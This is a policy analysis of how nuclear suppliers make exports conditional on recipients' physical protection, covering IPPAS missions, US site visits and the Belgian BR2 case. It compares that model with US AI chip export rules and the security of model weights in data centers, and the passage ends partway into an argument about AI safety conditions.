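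Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the experts compare the state's practices, as far as possible, with the main physical protection treaty and IAEA guidance. They make "recommendations" on matters that could directly affect security and "suggestions" on those with only an indirect effect. They also note good practices that other countries might copy. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, the team sends the host a confidential report about two months after the mission. The public gets a press release. The IAEA returns to check progress only if the host asks.

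Switzerland requested one such follow-up mission. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*, the team had eight international experts and one IAEA staff member. An official from the Swiss nuclear regulator had earlier advised treating a mission as a chance to challenge the national system, "but not as a grading".

The service had completed 100 missions in 60 countries by 2023. The IAEA counts 60 missions in Europe, 18 in Asia and the Pacific, 11 in Africa, nine in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in North America. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records five more between July 2024 and June 2025, which is about the usual pace.

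These totals overstate how much IPPAS reveals about the material that suppliers worry about. Some missions deal largely with radioactive sources in medicine and industry. The 100th, in Zambia, included a cancer hospital. Only 22 of the 100 missions were follow-ups, so at least 56 of the other 78 had not led to a return visit by the 100th mission, though some hosts had had little time to request one. According to NTI's 2026 assessment, only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested a mission in the previous five years.

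An IPPAS team may understand a country's security better than an American team does after a shorter visit. But the guidelines, as quoted in the Stanley Center's *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019), state that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The differences from the other kinds of checking are mostly about who controls the process:

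| | Safeguards inspection | US physical protection visit | IPPAS mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Safeguards agreement | Partner's permission | Host's request |
| Main question | Is the declared material still there? | Does the site meet the intent of INFCIRC/225? | How could the host improve its security? |
| Who proposes the sites | IAEA | US agencies | Host, in agreement with the IAEA |
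| Who receives the detailed findings | IAEA and the inspected state | US agencies, with a briefing for the partner | Host |

A completed IPPAS mission does not prove to a supplier that a recipient has kept its promise. The recipient might have left out the module on nuclear facilities, or received 30 serious recommendations and acted on none. American experts often serve on IPPAS teams, as GAO notes, but they serve as part of a confidential review for the host, not as inspectors for the United States.

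Suppliers could ask recipients to share their mission reports, which contain far more information than a press release. But hosts might become less candid, or stop inviting missions, if they could lose a fuel delivery over an unfavourable report. Confidentiality is probably one reason that countries with weaknesses to fix let foreign experts in.

INFCIRC/225 does not mention advisory missions. NTI wants the next revision to recognize their value, which might encourage more states to request them. A recipient could still choose not to request one.

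## What happened when protection fell short

On 21 visits between 1994 and 2010, American teams found that a foreign site did not meet the IAEA guidelines. The US government's first response in such cases, officials told GAO, was to encourage the partner to improve the site. It could also pay for the work, use a pending fuel licence as pressure, help the reactor switch to less dangerous fuel, take the material back or stop supply. It has used the milder responses fairly often and the severe ones hardly at all:

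| Response | Recorded use |
|---|---|
| Advice after a visit | Routine, with no count of how often partners followed it |
| Paid upgrades | Reactors in 10 partner countries by 2011 |
| Visit tied to a pending licence or a growing stock | At least five between 2000 and 2011 |
| Conversion to low-enriched fuel, or closure | 72 reactors by late 2010, of which 52 had used American HEU |
| Removal of material | More than 1,240 kg of American HEU by 2011 |
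| Suspension of supply | One reported case, in 2004 |
| Demand for return | Never, as of 2011 |

Not all of this was a response to poor security. The United States converted reactors because HEU is dangerous anywhere, including at well-guarded sites.

### Advice and paid upgrades

A supplier's advice sometimes led a recipient to improve its protection. In the clearest case in GAO's audit, DOE said that one country had installed the fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers that a U.S. team had recommended. GAO's auditors visited the site and saw an armed guard outside the building, a 12-foot fence going up around it, and work on a second fence, with barbed wire and motion detectors, around the whole research complex. The site had also hardened its central alarm station and put turnstiles at the entrance. Officials there said that the government had approved a new protection plan after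 the U.S. team's visit but had carried out only part of it, so DOE had slightly overstated the progress.

Some countries needed money as well as advice. DOE's Global Threat Reduction Initiative, set up in 2004, paid for upgrades at reactors that held American material and did not meet the guidelines. It could not pay for upgrades in high-income countries, which the United States expected to fund their own. National Security Council officials named three high-income countries where security might be weak. Records of visits to those countries showed sites that fell below the guidelines and teams that had trouble getting access. Offering money gives the supplier no influence over rich governments, because they don't need it.

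Other governments turned down the money. One refused upgrades at a research reactor for nine years. Two more would not accept security assistance until they had reached agreements with the United States on other nuclear matters, which suggests that they saw American concern about their reactors as leverage. The site supervisor who told a team in the early 2000s that security was a matter of national sovereignty also objected to some of the team's recommendations. GAO adds that some countries gave way under American pressure, and that DOE supplied equipment and technical help.

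### Visits while a licence was pending

An American export licence depends on adequate physical security, so the government can ask about guards while an application is pending and it can still refuse the shipment.

GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a US team visited a site after a partner applied for American highly enriched uranium to be sent there. Another team visited a site whose stock of American plutonium was about to grow. As requests for low-enriched uranium increased, the agencies began to give priority to visits to the countries making them too, and teams visited two sites before decisions on their licences.

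In each case the known result was a visit. GAO does not record whether the sites then improved, or whether the agencies delayed a licence until they did. NNSA and the NRC told GAO that the United States could attach extra conditions to a licence if necessary, but neither gave an example of doing so over physical protection.

### Less dangerous fuel, or none

A reactor without HEU or plutonium does not need Category I protection, and American law encourages the switch away from HEU. According to the U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports*, the NRC may license HEU as research reactor fuel only if no less enriched fuel will work in that reactor. The recipient must also promise to switch to a less enriched fuel once a suitable one exists. This is also a conduct condition, and a supplier can check it more easily than the quality of a guard force because enrichment can be measured.

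Removal goes further. By 2011 the Global Threat Reduction Initiative had removed American HEU from 24 countries and territories, including all of it from 15 of them. The second figure is probably the better measure. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) points out that a building with 100 tons of weapons-usable material poses much the same theft risk as one with 10, since either holds more than thieves could carry. Emptying a site removes both a target and a group of insiders who could reach the material.

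Officials told GAO that 12,400 of the roughly 17,500 kilograms of American HEU abroad were not eligible for return under the program. More than 10,000 of those kilograms were in fuel from special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and the United States had no approved way to dispose of that fuel. Officials said that the ineligible material was either in use or adequately protected. The program had removed around a quarter of the remaining 5,100 or so kilograms.

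The country that refused upgrades for nine years eventually gave up all its highly enriched uranium. This improved security, but nobody had persuaded the country to guard the reactor properly. Removing the material ends the need for the physical-protection condition at a site, so it is weak evidence that the condition works.

Later figures show a similar pattern, with DOE doing better at removing material than at changing how recipients ran their sites. In 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. GAO reported in 2015 that DOE had removed or disposed of more than 1,600 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, against a goal of 1,201. But it had upgraded 32 of a planned 43 buildings and converted 23 of a planned 34 foreign reactors. DOE officials blamed political problems, including access to key sites, and delays in developing low-enriched fuel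 for high-performance reactors. The comparison is rough because the goals may not have been equally ambitious.

### Belgium, the one reported suspension

A supplier seems to have stopped exports over physical protection in only one public case. The case concerns SCK CEN, the Belgian nuclear research centre at Mol, which runs its BR2 reactor on American HEU and makes medical isotopes.

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *A terrorist group's plot to create a radioactive dirty bomb*, US officials decided in 2004 to stop sending HEU until the centre significantly tightened its security. Belgium did not let private security guards carry firearms, and Washington doubted that the centre could respond adequately to an attack by Al Qaeda sympathizers. R. Jeffrey Smith, an editor at the same organisation, wrote in March 2016 that Belgium had resisted American pressure for years until Washington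 said it would stop supply.

The evidence for this case is thin. Both accounts come from one newsroom, and the first relies on an unnamed former official. Neither describes a formal refusal by the NRC, and no such refusal over physical protection is publicly known. The officials may simply have said informally that they would not ship. Such decisions can stay private, so there may have been others.

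The threat seems to have had some effect. Local police practised responding to a terrorist attack, although American experts still complained privately that the site had no armed guards. The suspension was probably short. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *BR-2 reactor in Belgium switched fuel providers, but keeps HEU* (2016) lists licence requests for 85.5 kilograms of HEU for BR2 in 2006 and 93.5 kilograms in 2010. If the 2006 request led to a delivery, the United States resumed supply about a decade before Belgium dealt with the main American complaint.

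In March 2016 Belgium sent 140 armed soldiers to its main nuclear sites, for reasons that went beyond American advice. In November 2015 investigators had searched a house rented by an alleged member of the terrorist cell behind that month's attacks in Paris, and found a video of the home of a scientist who had access to sensitive parts of the Mol centre. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Belgium orders immediate security upgrade at its nuclear sites*, a spokesman for the foreign minister said that the IAEA had suggested the deployment, the operator of the country's power reactors had requested it, and the practice of other countries had also influenced the decision. American officials had pointed to other countries' practice for years, so their advice may have helped.

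The United States had unusual power over the Mol reactor. The Brussels Times' *Threat to the Mol reactor* describes it as dependent on American uranium and puts the direct and indirect jobs at 4,700. But the centre is also one of the biggest producers of medical isotopes, so a long suspension of uranium supplies would have been hard to sustain because it could have harmed patients.

A supplier can also use the same leverage for purposes unrelated to security. The Brussels Times repeats a report in De Morgen that the Americans had threatened to stop supplying the reactor with fuel because they opposed strengthening the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty on reactor safety. The centre replied that it had no evidence of any effect on isotope production. A recipient that has seen a supplier make such a threat may be less ready to believe that the next one is about security.

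Licensing decisions since then have focused on how much HEU Belgium needs. *Application for HEU Export to Belgium Rolls Ahead* (Schneidmiller, 2016) reported that a transport company applied in mid-2016 to send BR2 another 144 kilograms. The NRC agreed but made the licence expire at the end of 2023 instead of 2026, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NRC OKs Highly Enriched Uranium Export to Belgium*, which quotes an estimate that the shipment was enough for five nuclear weapons. In a separate case, the Exchange Monitor's *NRC Halves Shipment of HEU to Belgium for Medical Isotopes* reports that the regulator approved only about 8 pounds of HEU for a Belgian isotope producer, because a French plant turned out to have nearly as much left over from an earlier export. The NRC is evidently willing to cut an order when it has a figure to justify the cut, but there is rarely such a figure for guarding.

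By 2014, Belgium and the United States had removed all of Belgium's excess fresh HEU and plutonium, according to a document in The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential papers. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the BR2 reactor's new low-enriched fuel has completed its tests and awaits the Belgian regulator's approval. Once BR2 switches to that fuel, Belgium will no longer need to import HEU for it. The United States will then lose most of its leverage over the reactor, but also its main reason for wanting that leverage.

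### Sanctions for other offences

The suppliers' formal sanctions are mainly for states that might be building a bomb. Under paragraph 17 of their guidelines, in the text the IAEA circulated in 2013, suppliers should consult promptly to establish what happened if one of them believes a recipient has broken an understanding based on the guidelines. Each should consider suspending transfers in the meantime. They should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with that recipient.

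This procedure could apply to a broken promise on physical protection, because such a promise is also an understanding based on the guidelines. But the paragraph specifically mentions nuclear explosions and the violation or illegal termination of safeguards, and its more specific provisions cover only non-proliferation and safeguards. If the IAEA reports a serious breach of a safeguards agreement, suppliers should consider suspending transfers while the agency investigates. If the IAEA's board then finds non-compliance, suppliers should hold a special meeting within a month.

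Weak physical protection has no equivalent trigger, because nobody has the authority to declare a country's protection inadequate. A nuclear test is hard to miss, and the IAEA has inspectors and a board that can declare a safeguards breach. A supplier that wanted to invoke paragraph 17 over weak protection would have to persuade the other suppliers using its own visit reports, which are usually confidential and which the recipient could dispute.

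The American right to demand the return of material is similarly limited. Agreements with states without nuclear weapons must include this right, but it applies only if the partner detonates a nuclear device, or terminates or breaks its safeguards agreement. Officials told GAO in 2011 that the United States had never used it.

Requiring the return of nuclear material would arguably work better as a response to weak guarding than to a nuclear test. A government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to hand back its plutonium, but one with a badly guarded research reactor may be glad to be rid of old fuel, as the removal program has shown. Without a legal right to the material's return, though, the United States has to ask for it and often has to pay.

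### Why leverage fades

Under the U.S. Code (2023), the export licensing criteria on safeguards and explosive use cover earlier exports as well as the proposed one, but the criterion on physical security covers only the proposed export and any nuclear material the recipient uses in it or produces with it. A partner with a poorly guarded stock from the 1980s could therefore meet the physical security criterion for a new shipment to a different, well-guarded site. Cooperation agreements often last 30 years or more, and as GAO points out, assurances given when the material ships do not guarantee that anyone will know decades later how well it is guarded.

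A recipient that will need more fuel has a reason to keep its supplier satisfied. It loses that reason once its reactor closes, even if it still holds a pool of spent HEU. The closed site may be the more worrying one, since its fuel becomes easier to steal with age.

A supplier can keep its leverage for longer if the recipient will need its permission for something else. For example, the United States must approve the reprocessing of material it has supplied. India accepted consultation visits to its reprocessing plants, and it had a continuing reason to do so because it needed that approval after delivery.

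Competition also weakens a supplier's position, as the State Department argued when it opposed inspection rights. American exporters are already at a disadvantage, and demanding better physical protection from buyers would add to it. A study by the law firm Pillsbury found that four US government bodies administer four different sets of nuclear export rules, whereas most of the rival suppliers it examined have a single licensing agency.

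The suppliers' common guidelines only partly limit this competition. A rival that follows them must ask for physical protection, but it can accept a written promise without checking it. The United States can then lose a sale by checking whether the customer keeps its promise. This is a bigger problem for ordinary reactor fuel, which customers can buy from several countries, than it was for BR2's HEU. As reactors give up HEU, more of the trade will be in fuel that gives the supplier less power over the customer but is also less dangerous.

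### What a supplier club can agree on

Suppliers could avoid undercutting one another if they all promised to suspend exports to recipients with weak physical protection. They would have to write that promise into the guidelines, and any change to the guidelines requires unanimous consent.

A new sanction would be difficult to adopt because Brazil and China are both members, and either could block it alone. Brazil already objects to making technical cooperation conditional on security measures. Maletta and colleagues report that China sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on access to peaceful technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each adopted with more support than the last. Developing states have used the debates around these resolutions to criticize export controls.

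In 2008 the suppliers waived their main safeguards condition for India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group, although a rule of unanimity should at least protect existing conditions. The US Congress had authorised the president in 2006 to exempt India from the equivalent American requirement, provided that the group agreed by consensus to permit the trade. After the group agreed, the president made the necessary determination on September 10, 2008. Congress approved the US-India nuclear cooperation agreement in October, and it entered into force on December 6.

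The suppliers exempted India from the condition they cared about most because their most powerful member wanted a closer relationship with India. Any member could have blocked the exemption, and none did. The physical-protection requirement still applied to India, but a recipient with similar political weight could reasonably doubt that the suppliers would cut off its fuel over inadequate protection, such as a poor alarm system.

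### Cooperation or threats

The American agencies told GAO that cooperation was the better approach. The NRC described physical protection as one part of a wider relationship with each partner, and said its staff reviewed all available information on a country's protection and threats before issuing a licence. NNSA feared that pressing partners too hard could leave material less secure.

Much of the record supports cooperating with recipients over threatening to stop their supply. New fences, upgrades in 10 countries and the removal of highly enriched uranium all depended on the recipient's consent, which a threat might have made harder to obtain. If a supplier stops shipments, the recipient also keeps whatever it has already received and has less reason to let the supplier's officials visit.

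But the record cannot show that cooperation achieved more than threats would have, because the United States hardly ever made threats. The one time it reportedly did, the target was Belgium, which then acted after years of resisting advice. Elsewhere, cooperation failed for long periods, as in the country that refused upgrades for nine years. Some of what the agencies call cooperation also took place while the partner was waiting for a licence, so the possibility that the licence would be refused may have helped even when nobody mentioned it.

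Threats and cooperation probably suit different recipients. Help and money make sense for a government that would like better security but cannot afford it. A rich government that disagrees about the risk has no use for help or money, so a supplier may get further by withholding fuel that the government cannot easily buy elsewhere. Neither approach is much use with a country that has stopped buying and is on bad terms with the supplier, even if it still holds the supplier's material.

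## How far the model carries over to AI security

The closest the United States has come to a physical-protection condition for AI is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It made security requirements a condition of supplying large numbers of American chips to foreign data centers, and in places those requirements went further than the nuclear guidelines. The bureau issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration and dropped it four months later, without ever enforcing it. Most of what the United States has published since then concerns who uses the chips rather than how well they are guarded.

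### What chip buyers have had to promise

The diffusion rule rationed computing power for most buyers outside the United States and 18 allies. BIS measured this in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H200 scores a little under 16,000. A buyer could import about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence, and BIS would normally approve licences for about 50,000 per country through 2027. A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user". If approved, it could build up to the equivalent of 320,000 H200s in one country by 2027, but it had to follow security guidelines.

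Many of these requirements resemble those for nuclear physical protection. The site needed either guards on patrol day and night or perimeter sensors and a response within 15 minutes. Only vetted staff could enter unescorted, and the operator had to run a program against insider threats. Chips in transit needed an unbroken chain of custody, and the operator had to report any theft or tampering within 30 days.

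Other guidelines covered digital security. The site had to meet NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, at the FedRAMP High level, which federal agencies require of cloud services that hold their most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. If the site held the weights of an advanced unpublished model, the operator had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave.

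The operator also had to report the number of chips at each site to BIS twice a year and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities. If it failed to comply, BIS could revoke its status or refuse it further chips.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American allies protested. No buyer's security was ever judged against it, so it is evidence only of what a government was willing to write down.

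Individual deals took its place. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The department said the approvals were conditional on rigorous security and reporting requirements but did not specify them in its announcement.

The January 2026 policy on sales to China is public, and its security requirement is minimal. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review must describe the physical security of the site that will receive the chips. The rule sets no standard for judging the description, although BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before each shipment, but the rule does not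 require an independent inspection of the site. One clause bars recipients that rent out computing power from passing weights trained on the chips to anyone they have not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The Commerce Department then tried again to write a worldwide rule. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on March 6 that officials had drafted regulations requiring American permission for virtually all AI chip exports. The draft would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers and on what conditions, possibly including the on-site inspections that All About Industries had reported. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, the draft was the bureau's sixth version and ran to 129 pages. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's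 position, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". The department withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official described the discussions as preliminary.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules for the UAE, calling the change "enhanced favorable treatment" (BIS, 2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), BIS pointed to the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. These commitments sound like the government assurances given for nuclear supply.

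The condition on G42 and Core42 is different because it concerns who owns the data center, not how the owner runs it. Their approval lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a related provision, which ties their eligibility to becoming "U.S. companies" by April 10.

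The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to any data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, and it formally rescinds the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists four main changes. None sets a security standard for data centers, and one removes advanced model weights from the list of controlled items.

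American policy has drifted from conduct conditions toward diversion conditions. The terms for the Gulf may be strict, but they are unpublished, so other buyers and suppliers cannot copy them.

### The two arrangements compared

| Part | Nuclear supply | AI chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| Thing protected | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Chips, model weights and access to computing power |
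| Grading | Type, amount and enrichment of the material | Volume of computing power; the diffusion rule added terms for advanced weights |
| Shared standard | INFCIRC/225 | No international one; the diffusion rule used US federal standards |
| Assurance | From the recipient's government, before a transfer | Mostly from companies, sometimes backed by their government |
| Checker's access | Visits, with the recipient's permission | Audits and on-site reviews under the diffusion rule; in later rules, whatever BIS arranges |
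| Supplier's leverage | New fuel, and approval for later uses such as reprocessing | New chips |

The nuclear model carries over best to chips, which are physical and come from few firms. A thief has to reach a chip and carry it away, so fences, alarms and guards hinder chip theft much as they hinder the theft of nuclear fuel.

Chips should also be easier to track than uranium, because a chip can carry a serial number and does not turn into something else with use. The site-by-site counts in the diffusion rule would have given BIS a fuller record of chips than American agencies kept of HEU abroad.

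A count supplied by the operator can still be false. The diffusion rule therefore called for some applicants to explain how they would prove that chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested timing signals to nearby secure servers. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal travels from a server to a chip and back within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 200 kilometres away, regardless of the operator's records. This check is cheap to run and has no nuclear equivalent, but it establishes only where the chip is.

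The condition can also continue to apply to the goods after they change hands, as Australia's does to its uranium. The November 2026 rule applies if a data center starts serving restricted customers years after delivery, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale.

Like a nuclear recipient, an AI developer has its own reasons to prevent theft, since it spent a lot of money training its model. But the developer bears only part of the loss. If a thief uses the model to attack hospitals in another country, the developer does not pay for the damage, so it will probably spend less on security than the supplier would like. A company that rents out chips has even less reason to be strict about its customers, because it earns as much from a forbidden customer as from a permitted one.

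### Theft that leaves everything in place

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so no inventory will reveal the theft, and the developer and supplier might not learn of it until the model turns up elsewhere.

An intruder may also finish copying a model's weights before any response force arrives. If the weights filled one terabyte, to take an illustrative figure, an intruder could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in a little over 13 minutes. That is less than the 15 minutes the diffusion rule allowed for a response to a perimeter alarm, and an intruder on the network would not set off that alarm.

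The rule's limits on data flow were a sensible answer. Operators had to determine how much data each connection needed to carry and cap it at that amount. If the weights could still leak out through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a few well-defined functions, such as answering users' questions. For the one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. Such a cap slows an attacker, but as at a fuel store, the delay is useful only once someone has detected the attack.

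Attackers can also try repeatedly from abroad, with little expense or risk of arrest. Nuclear planners may set the probability of an attempt to 1 for convenience, but that figure may be accurate for a leading AI developer.

Theft is also harder to reverse for AI than for nuclear material. A nuclear supplier can sometimes correct a mistake by taking the material back, but a thief who returns a file may have kept copies. An AI security condition therefore has to work almost entirely by preventing theft.

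A person can even misuse a chip without stealing or copying anything, by logging in from another country, whereas nobody can use uranium from a distance. Until November 2026, American export controls did not generally prevent this. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. Every chip could stay in its rack, behind a fence, while a company that was not allowed to buy the chips used them to train a model.

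### Grading three sites

Annex C grades nuclear material by how useful it would be to a bomb-maker. The obvious substitute for AI is the number of chips, which is easy to count. Consider three data centers:

- Site A has 1,000 chips and runs a model whose weights anyone can download.
- Site B has 100,000 chips and rents them to customers, whose own models are less capable than the best public ones.
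- Site C has 100,000 chips and holds the weights of an unreleased frontier model, one more capable than anything public.

| Site | Grade by number of chips | Grade by what stolen weights could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low |
| B | High | Low |
| C | High | High |

Sites B and C rank equally high by chip count, but B ranks as low as A by the weights it holds, because a thief at either A or B would gain little that was not already on the internet. If the government requires the same protection at B and C, it either burdens B with precautions it does not need or leaves C with too few.

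Suppose the owner of Site C installs a second copy of its weights at Site A, to serve customers there faster. Site A still has 1,000 chips and the lowest grade by chip count, but it is now as attractive to a weight thief as Site C. A model that took an enormous cluster to train can run on a fairly small one, so grading sites by chip count fails to identify the site where the weights are easiest to steal.

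The chip count still matters because a forbidden customer that got into Site B could train its own model on 100,000 chips. Site B therefore needs to screen customers carefully and check what they are running. INFCIRC/225 deals with a similar problem by grading a site separately for theft and for sabotage. AI sites would need one grade for the computing power an outsider could misuse and another for the weights an outsider could copy.

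The diffusion rule partly did this. If the chips were H200s, Site A could have bought them all in one year without a licence or any security terms. Sites B and C were far over the normal limit for a whole country, so their owners would have needed validated status. Site C would also have had to meet the extra terms for weights. Those terms would have applied to Site A too once Site C's owner put a copy of the weights there, because the rule allowed companies to keep advanced weights abroad only in facilities that met its main security requirements, whether or not the facility had validated status.

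The November 2026 rule uses only the measure based on computing power, with a threshold of 12 million TPP provided to restricted customers, or roughly 760 H200s. That suits a rule about remote access, but BIS has removed the category of advanced weights without replacing it.

Grading by model weights is difficult because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is the way an inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Developers test for particular abilities, and experts disagree about what the results mean. Developers can calculate training compute, which the diffusion rule used, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A supplier would also have to ask companies what unreleased models they hold, and few companies will want to tell a foreign government.

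A model's grade also changes over time. It normally falls, because stealing a secret model matters less once a public one is as good, whereas the category of spent research-reactor fuel can rise. The diffusion rule allowed for this by exempting models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. If BIS had kept the rule, its controls on model weights would have loosened automatically with every better public release.

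### The missing standard

A nuclear supplier can write "INFCIRC/225" into an agreement and both governments know which document it means, but no AI document has that standing. The diffusion rule relied on American federal standards, which would have been awkward abroad however good they were, because recipients had no part in writing them. The nuclear suppliers had a similar problem until they adopted the IAEA's recommendations in 2013.

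The American standards also leave gaps. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reviews the most widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It finds that none was written with AI training in mind. Most of the controls remain useful, but they were designed for a different kind of building.

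Ordinary data centers concentrate their defences where data enters and leaves. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between the chips, at volumes that may be too great for security tools to inspect. An intruder who gets inside may therefore meet few checks. The small controllers that start, stop and update the servers are another weak point, because an intruder who takes them over can spread through the whole cluster.

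Training also produces checkpoints, which are portable copies of the partly trained model that engineers save so they can restart after a failure. The study finds that existing standards do not cover checkpoints well enough. A company could guard the finished weights carefully and still have an almost finished version stolen from its backup storage.

The study recommends keeping the existing standards and adding a supplement for AI. This is probably the fastest route, since auditors already know those standards. The study covers only training sites with a single owner and a single user, so it would help Site C more than Site B, where hundreds of customers might share the machines.

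Unlike the federal standards, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably defeat. A developer at the lowest level could probably stop amateurs, one at the third level could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at the fifth could probably stop the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority.

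These levels work like a published set of design basis threats, whereas in nuclear security each state chooses its own and keeps it secret. A chip licence that required RAND's level three would leave much less doubt about which attackers the site had to withstand. The supplier would still have to find out whether the site had reached that level, which is also a problem in nuclear security. An inspector can easily check the diffusion rule's ban on windows in server areas, but would find it much harder to check the requirement for "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering".

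Testing would help, and the federal controls listed in the diffusion rule include penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. These tests resemble the force-on-force exercises at nuclear sites but are cheaper to repeat.

Any shared AI standard would need more frequent revision than INFCIRC/225, because data center hardware changes completely several times in the 18 years between editions. NTI's proposal to leave technical methods to guides that can change faster seems better suited to AI than to nuclear security.

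### When the recipient is a company

With chips, the supplier can set terms for the operator directly, instead of relying on a government to pass them on. The nuclear system is weakest where the recipient government lacks a working regulator. That weakness matters less for chips if the company that agreed to the terms also employs the guards.

Access is also easier to negotiate, because a company seeking a valuable status under the diffusion rule cannot ask to inspect the Commerce Department in return. The rule made on-site reviews a condition of that status. BIS would still have needed enough inspectors to avoid the long gaps between U.S. visits to foreign nuclear sites.

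But a company has no police or intelligence service, and it cannot resist its own state. The diffusion rule required each operator to have procedures to prevent the seizure of its chips, which might stop a gang but would hardly stop the country's army. For companies that wanted validated status in a country outside the group of allies, the rule also called for an arrangement between that country's government and Washington, and BIS could revoke the status if either government withdrew. Having promises from both the company that runs the site and a government that agrees not to interfere is arguably better than having either promise alone.

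Companies also change owners, merge and move. If a rule relies on a company's nationality, as the UAE rule does with G42, the supplier may have to reassess the buyer after every change of ownership, a problem that rarely arises with states.

In the November 2026 rule, BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the export control system. Unlike a nuclear supplier, BIS doesn't ask governments for a promise before shipment. It only warns that they may be penalised later, so they have to guess how much enforcement would satisfy the US government.

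### New chips as leverage

Data centers need new chips somewhat as reactors need fresh fuel, because each generation of chips is faster than the last and a data center with old ones cannot compete for long. The need is weaker, though, because a data center can keep running on old chips, while a reactor eventually stops without fresh fuel.

Under the diffusion rule, the ceiling for a validated company in one country was to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, from about 40,000 H200s to 320,000. A company that filled its first allowance and then lost its status could have ended up with an eighth of the computing power of a competitor that kept the rules. BIS also planned to limit most licences for these chips to one year instead of the usual four, so buyers would have had to reapply every year.

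Losing leverage over a buyer is also less dangerous with chips than with HEU, which remains useful to a bomb-maker long after its owner stops buying. If a data center stops buying chips, the ones it has lose value, and publicly available models will probably overtake the models it holds. By the time the supplier has no influence left, the data center may have much less to protect.

Rival suppliers are the main limit on this leverage. Chinese companies also make AI chips, and a buyer that dislikes American conditions can turn to them, though their chips have so far been weaker. The diffusion rule tried to prevent this by requiring validated companies to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese firms. This requirement keeps a buyer dependent on American chips after it accepts the conditions, but it also gives the buyer another reason to refuse them.

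For now, many buyers seem to prefer American chips. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, the Gulf states have bet heavily on Nvidia for projects from Abu Dhabi's AI campus to Saudi Arabia's data centers. A country that has built data centers and power plants for one supplier's chips cannot easily switch. The dependence is partly mutual, because American companies also operate data centers in the UAE and would suffer if Washington cut off the supply.

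The United States can also set conditions without the consent of the 47 other governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because its rules apply to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped. It can therefore adopt or drop conditions quickly. The nuclear clause has lasted since 1975 partly because changing the guidelines requires unanimous agreement and dropping the American guarantee requires a vote in Congress. The security terms for chips were in an agency rule, which the next administration abandoned within months.

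A government also has less leverage to demand security conditions if it uses that leverage to get other things. Axios reports that President Trump sees chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries. A buyer that has already given Washington investment or diplomatic support in exchange for chips has less reason to accept guards and audits, and officials who want the deal have less reason to insist on them.

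## How far the model carries over to AI safety

By setting terms for how a recipient trains, tests and releases its models, a safety condition on AI chips would reach further into a company's business than rules about guards and networks do. The argument for it from the nuclear trade runs as follows:

1. Suppliers already make exports depend on how recipients run their own sites.
2. They justify this by the harm that a lapse could do in other countries.
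3. Unsafe AI development could also do harm in other countries.
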